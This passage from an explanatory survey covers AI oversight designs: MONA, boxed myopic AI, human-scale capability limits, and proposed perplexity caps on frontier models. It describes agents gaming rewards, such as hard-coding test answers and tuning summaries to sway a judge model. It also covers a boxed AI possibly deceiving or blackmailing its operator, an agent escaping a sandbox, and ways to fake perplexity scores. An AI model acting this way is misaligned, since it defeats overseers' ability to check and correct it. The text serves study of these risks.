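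These tasks were designed to reward cheating, so they show that MONA can prevent it but not how often ordinary training would cause it. *SpecBench* (2026) gives some evidence that cheating increases with task length. The gap between coding agents' apparent and real success widened from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. But the study varied how long the agents worked, not how far ahead their training rewards reached.

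### How long-term aims can return

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this on the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model read each summary and decide on the loan. They then approved the summaries that led to the right decision. The agent learned to adjust the tone of its summaries so that the copy took nationality into account. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the approval for that step now included the later reward.

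An overseer can base her approval on pure judgement, measured results or many things in between. The safest approach is to approve a step only if she could finish the plan herself, but this is also the most restrictive. She could instead judge whether the step looks useful, assuming the agent will carry on competently. Or she could consult a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But traders might notice that a summary hides the applicant's nationality, correctly predict a high reward and drive up the approval without telling her why. If she waits for the actual result and bases her approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

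The agent could also develop long-term aims of its own. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might acquire goals that differ from its reward, and take a single step that commits its later self to them. MONA wouldn't reward this, but it doesn't rule it out. A harmful plan could also consist of steps that each look good to the overseer.

The agent can also still cheat within a single step. In the programming task, it sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. An overseer therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough to judge. This may be hard with a very capable agent, since one message or piece of code could do a lot of damage.

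Rewarding an AI only for short-term results can itself cause harm if nobody considers the long-term effects. *Position* (2026) argues that rewarding a chatbot turn by turn favours agreeable replies that keep the conversation going, while harm to the user's well-being appears later. It describes a reported case in which a user under growing stress asked for sanity checks, and the chatbot carried on as before. MONA would help only if the overseer could tell from a single reply where the conversation was heading.

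### The overseer's foresight as a ceiling

An agent trained with MONA can do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do after taking over from the agent, the agent will perform at least as well as the expert. Suppose a chess player bases her approval of each move on her chances of winning from the resulting position. The agent can compare every legal move by this standard, including moves she would never have considered. If her estimates matched a perfect player's, the agent would learn to play perfectly.

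MONA therefore limits an agent to moves the overseer can recognise as good, though these may be much better than any she could think of herself. It could teach an agent the queen sacrifice that a quantilizer over club players' moves would almost never play, if she follows the line and sees that it wins. She could also ask the agent to explain a move first, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations give the agent another way to win undeserved approval.

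MONA loses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol at first looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would probably have given it little approval. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. In Go this loss would bring no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly and a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer often can't tell which.

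How much MONA would reduce performance on ordinary tasks is unknown, because all three tests involved a flawed reward. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that agents working in a computer terminal became more reliable when they trained on longer stretches of work, but only up to a point. That study concerned the length of the training examples, not how far ahead rewards counted, but if the same pattern held for rewards, a moderately short horizon might reduce performance only slightly.

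In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time, whose reward hacking people could still detect and correct. They intended it for much more capable systems, or for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. They didn't test whether people could predict what a MONA agent would do. The argument that people could do so rests on the overseer having approved of similar steps in training.

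### Replacing the ideal overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a program with the right way to do the task built in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval that a model had learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the chance that it belonged to the cheating strategy, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second.

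| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they are not an independent replication. Heath did rerun a simpler version of the experiment that uses no neural network.

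The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Longer training might have improved its performance or brought the cheating back. The classifiers had also learned from examples of this particular trick, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because the overseer doesn't need to know the trick.

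### Supervising steps instead of results

MONA is part of a wider effort to judge AI systems by how they work rather than by what they achieve. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* traces the idea mainly to Paul Christiano and cites an earlier post by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought.

One reason to supervise steps is that results may come too late or not at all. Nobody can train a system on the outcomes of thirty-year forecasts, but people can check whether a forecast uses sound data and reasonable assumptions. Another reason is that a system can't manipulate a measure of results if its training doesn't use one. But the approach requires people to divide a long task into parts they can judge separately, and many tasks may not divide that way. Developers will also be tempted to train the whole system on final results, since this usually improves whatever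 they are measuring.

Judging a system's work step by step can improve its performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on each step of a solution produced better results in mathematics than feedback on the final answer alone. But step-by-step feedback does not by itself prevent multi-step cheating. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary agents received a reward for each step, and they cheated because rewards from later steps still counted towards earlier ones.

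### An AI in a sealed room

According to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, one main ingredient of process-based supervision is keeping the AI in a box, with no access to the outside world, while it thinks. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, had already combined such a box with a short horizon. In their design, boxed myopic AI (BoMAI), a computer shares a sealed room with a human operator. The AI writes text on a screen, and the operator replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the AI tries to maximise only the rewards from the current episode.

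BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the episode is over and its rewards are fixed. Gaining power outside would therefore earn it no reward. The design limits the AI's incentives but doesn't make its plans easier to follow, because BoMAI can still plan within the episode without any limit on depth or computation.

BoMAI learns by weighing many possible models of the world, and sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, while relying on the mentor less and less often. The proof assumes that one of these models is correct, so BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world many times over, which is far beyond any real computer.

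The safety result needs a further assumption. BoMAI might learn a model of the world in which its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and in which it could trick the operator into having someone change that number after the episode. It would then have a reason to influence the outside world. To make such models unlikely, Cohen and colleagues penalise world models that use a lot of memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is less than 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra units reduce the weight about a thousandfold.

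They then assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true model. The intuition is that simulating the room and the world outside takes more memory than simulating the room alone. They support this with the finding that, among programs that did well on a set of standard tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This is far from showing that the assumption holds for a model of the real world.

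If it does hold, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models gets closer to 1 as β gets smaller, but the proof puts no limit on how long this takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, before it knew enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans.

BoMAI could still mislead the operator, because it is rewarded for convincing answers, whether or not they are right. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best arguments against its proposal. They are more concerned about blackmail, in which BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it got a high reward. They answer that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing.

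## Proposals to hold machines at human scale

BoMAI's designers put no limit on how much the machine computes inside its room. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. They would keep such a system no more capable than an average person, so that people do not lose control of it.

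### Mistakes made on purpose

A machine is called artificially stupid at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to match people. Designers first did this to make machines seem human. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that a computer posing as a person in a written conversation would have to get some arithmetic wrong on purpose, because its accuracy would give it away. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English, convinced 33 percent of judges that it was human. Video game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot so that players can see where the attack comes from.

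These tricks hide an ability without removing it. The program controlling the enemy still has the player's exact position, so its next shot can be perfect. A supervisor might be worse off with such a machine, because its mistakes would lead her to underestimate it. To make the machine safer, designers would have to remove the ability.

### Limits based on the brain

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, therefore recommend restricting the machine's resources to human levels or below.

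| Resource | Estimate for people | Recommendation for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | 10^10 to 10^15 bits | About 10^7 bits, and never more than 10 gigabytes |
| Working memory | 7 ± 2 items | Two or three pointers to items in long-term storage |
| Time to process a complex image | Up to 100 milliseconds | An artificial delay that depends on the content |
| Computation | At most 10^17 operations a second | No more than a person, along with limits on software |

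The recommended storage is a hundred-millionth of the highest estimate of the brain's capacity. Turing thought that 10^7 bits might be enough for a convincing conversation, and a machine might store information more compactly than people do. A machine with 10 gigabytes could hold most of English Wikipedia in compressed form, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider superhuman knowledge.

A useful cap is hard to find anywhere in this range. At 16 bits per weight, even the smallest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained takes up about 1.4 × 10^8 bits, 14 times the recommended limit. That limit would rule out nearly all modern neural networks. But a cap at the highest estimate for the brain would leave room for about 60 language models with a trillion weights each, since each model takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits.

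The estimates of computation are just as uncertain. The 10^17 operations a second comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and another estimate in the 2020 paper is a thousand times lower. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per weight to produce a token. At the higher figure, a trillion-weight model could produce 50,000 tokens a second, spread over many conversations. A person would need two and a half hours to read one second's output. At the lower figure, the model could produce 50 tokens a second, which is still about nine times as fast as people read.

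Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that capping operations is not enough. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and the brain may not use the best algorithms, so a machine could do more with the same number of operations. Ruoss and colleagues' grandmaster-level chess transformer uses 427 billion operations per move, so a machine limited to 10^17 operations a second could choose more than 200,000 moves in that second, far more than a person could.

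Artificial delays would not restrict a wide search much either. Hick's law, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite, describes how long people take to choose. For n equally likely options, the time is

a + b log₂ n,

where a and b are constants. If designers modelled the delay on this law, a machine choosing among a million options would wait less than seven times as long as one choosing among eight, because log₂ n rises only from 3 to 20.

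In their 2018 paper, Trazzi and Yampolskiy conclude that designers must also define the machine's algorithms and structure precisely enough to be sure that it works more slowly than people. This is very hard to do for a trained neural network, because its developers do not write the algorithm. They add that specifying human limits is as hard as building a machine that can pass for a person. A program that could predict which questions people can answer in a given time, and what they would probably say, could use those predictions to imitate them.

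The 2018 paper also suggests that designers may need to copy some human biases, which would give the machine its supervisors' blind spots.

### Limits on long-term planning

A regulator could restrict the planning horizon instead of the hardware. A system rewarded for results a year from now has an incentive to acquire money, access and influence early, because these help with almost any later aim. MONA and BoMAI weaken this incentive by cutting off later rewards. A rule could require developers of highly capable systems to do the same, or forbid them to train such systems for distant results at all.

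A long horizon would be difficult to define. With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives a rough measure of how many steps matter. This is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so a developer can make the horizon ten times longer by changing one number in the training program. An inspector could not read this number from the finished network's weights, so the rule would depend on access to training records. The rule would also have to define a step, which might be one token for a chatbot but a day's work for an agent that manages a project.

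A language model might also learn to plan far ahead by imitating people's long-term plans in its training text, even if its developers reward only short-term results. The rule would also forbid much useful work, because companies want agents that can complete whole projects. Aguirre (2025) goes further in *How to not build AGI* and proposes a way to prevent anyone from building AGI.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

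In 2026 some leading AI companies began to discuss limits on how intelligent their models should become. In October Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that the idea was gaining support at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a formal proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

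OpenAI proposes that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The main reason, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

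OpenAI's proposal to limit how much smarter than people AI can get is close to the argument for human-scale AI, but it would let machines exceed human level and move further ahead whenever people had good enough means of oversight. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

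### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case eight days earlier. The measurement applies to pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. For a text of n tokens, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to token i before seeing it. Then

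log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

and perplexity is e raised to this power. Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss, and lower is better.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ¼, their product is 1/256. The log-perplexity is (ln 256)/4, or 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give probabilities of ½, ½, ¼ and ½. Their product is 1/32, so its log-perplexity is 0.87 and its perplexity is 2.4.

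Better prediction also allows better compression. A suitable code can store a token with a probability of ½ in one bit, one with ¼ in two bits and one with ⅛ in three. The first model could therefore compress the text to eight bits and the second to five. Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training better compressors, so the pace of this work is key to understanding progress in the field.

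The log-perplexities in the next table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's figures. The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
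| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

These small differences add up over a text. On a 100-token passage, the third model would give the correct text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 would (e^(100 × 0.15) ≈ 3.3 million).

No score in the table marks the point at which people can no longer follow a model's strategies. The limit would also leave a model's search unrestricted, because writing a chain of thought does not lower the model's perplexity, as overfeed.news reports. A model that answers at once has the same score as a copy that reasons for a week.

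### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own scores. He agrees that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

A limit on pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and assist users. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

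OpenAI's history supports this objection. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the company's progress in those years, which came from later training and longer reasoning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue if models' perplexity were held fixed. The study fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models on a common scale, from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained version. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year with release date. The best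 open models of the period gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued with perplexity held fixed (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent).

Ivanov is unsure whether the result also holds for the leading companies. If it does, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller because the companies in the study were free to improve pretraining, and under a cap they would probably put more effort into everything else.

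The second problem is that developers could easily make their scores look worse. Suppose a company adds a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary and makes the model give it a probability of 14 percent at every step. All other probabilities shrink by 14 percent, which adds −ln 0.86, or 0.15, to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.76 would now score 0.91, the same as GPT-4, but its users could ignore the extra token. An inspector would notice a trick this crude, but subtler changes to the training might be harder to detect, and 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan thinks such evasion would cost a developer almost nothing.

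Even honestly reported scores can be hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models give a passage the same probability of 1/256, but one splits it into four tokens and the other into three, their perplexities are 4 and 6.3. Ivanov corrected for this, and a regulator could do the same by requiring all developers to use the same test text and the same unit of length. The regulator would also have to keep the text secret, because a model that had trained on it would score too well.

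The third problem is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks it trains models on, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A cap on perplexity could therefore increase the selection pressure that quantilizers and similar designs are meant to reduce.

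Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as one of several measures, along with the model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring the ability to evade monitoring is closest to the aims of human-scale AI, because it concerns what people can still observe.

### Understandable strategies or less dangerous systems

Michie's human window and limits on opaque serial depth are both meant to produce strategies that people can follow. Either could succeed without making a machine weaker than people, but the machine could still carry out a harmful plan if nobody read it.

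Trazzi and Yampolskiy mainly want to prevent machines from overpowering people. Their limits might produce a slow system with little memory whose choices are still as hard to understand as Quinlan's decision tree. Limits on long-term planning are also meant to reduce danger. They remove a motive for seeking power, but the system can still use any method within its planning horizon.

OpenAI's proposal belongs partly to each group because it makes permission to build stronger systems depend on people's ability to monitor them. But monitoring a machine does not require understanding its strategy. A bank can confirm that a trading program stays within its legal limits without knowing why the program buys one share and sells another. Perplexity does not apply to a system like AlphaZero, which produces no text.

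Developers might therefore satisfy one kind of rule but not the other. People who want to learn from a machine, or take over its work in an emergency, need to understand its strategy. If the worry is that a machine might seize control of a power grid, keeping it too weak to do so may be enough.

### Better algorithms and larger groups

Any fixed limit on computation becomes less strict as algorithms improve. The research group Epoch AI explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Suppose efficiency doubles every year. After five years, a developer within the original limit could achieve what once took 32 times that much computation. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to halve the limit every year, and setting that rate would require measuring how quickly efficiency improves.

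A perplexity limit partly avoids this problem, because perplexity reflects gains in pretraining efficiency. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said in a personal comment quoted by thezvi that perplexity is a better basis for slowing AI than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

Developers could also combine many machines that each stay within the limit. Bostrom uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing intelligence. Trazzi and Yampolskiy mention this possibility in the 2020 paper, but their recommendations cover only a single machine. The Navier–Stokes proof, which took 10,000 agents, shows what a large group of agents can achieve, although those agents were not limited to human scale.

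A group of agents can search further than any of its members. If each agent may look only five plies ahead in a game, one agent can pass the position at the end of its line to another, which looks five plies further. Ten agents working in turn would reach a depth of 50. Supervisors could read the messages between agents, but a large group would soon produce too many to read. Spending one minute a day on each of 10,000 agents would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight hours each.

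Regulators could cap the total computation spent on a task instead of the computation of each agent. They would then have to decide which agents are working on the same task, and a developer could divide a project among subsidiaries or customers to stay under the cap. Limits on hardware also get little help from prices. At the 2017 price of 5 cents a gigabyte, 10^15 bits of storage would have cost about $6,000. (The 2018 paper puts it at about $50,000, apparently by confusing bits with bytes.)

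### Competition and outside checks

A company that accepts a limit alone may lose customers without making the world much safer, since a rival can build the more powerful system anyway. OpenAI argues for shared rules partly for this reason. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it paused training and tests of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

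Governments may also be reluctant to enforce limits. OpenAI notes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that expects other countries to cheat has a reason to let its own companies exceed the limits, particularly when the systems have military uses.

An agreement would be easier to keep if each company could check that the others were complying, but checking can reveal valuable secrets. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer view of its position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had the same problem. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central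 points.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators with that access could run a secret test text through a model and confirm, without publishing the score, that it was below an agreed limit. They could also look for tricks such as the meaningless token. But they could do this only at companies that let them in, and anyone who downloads a model whose weights are already public can train it further.
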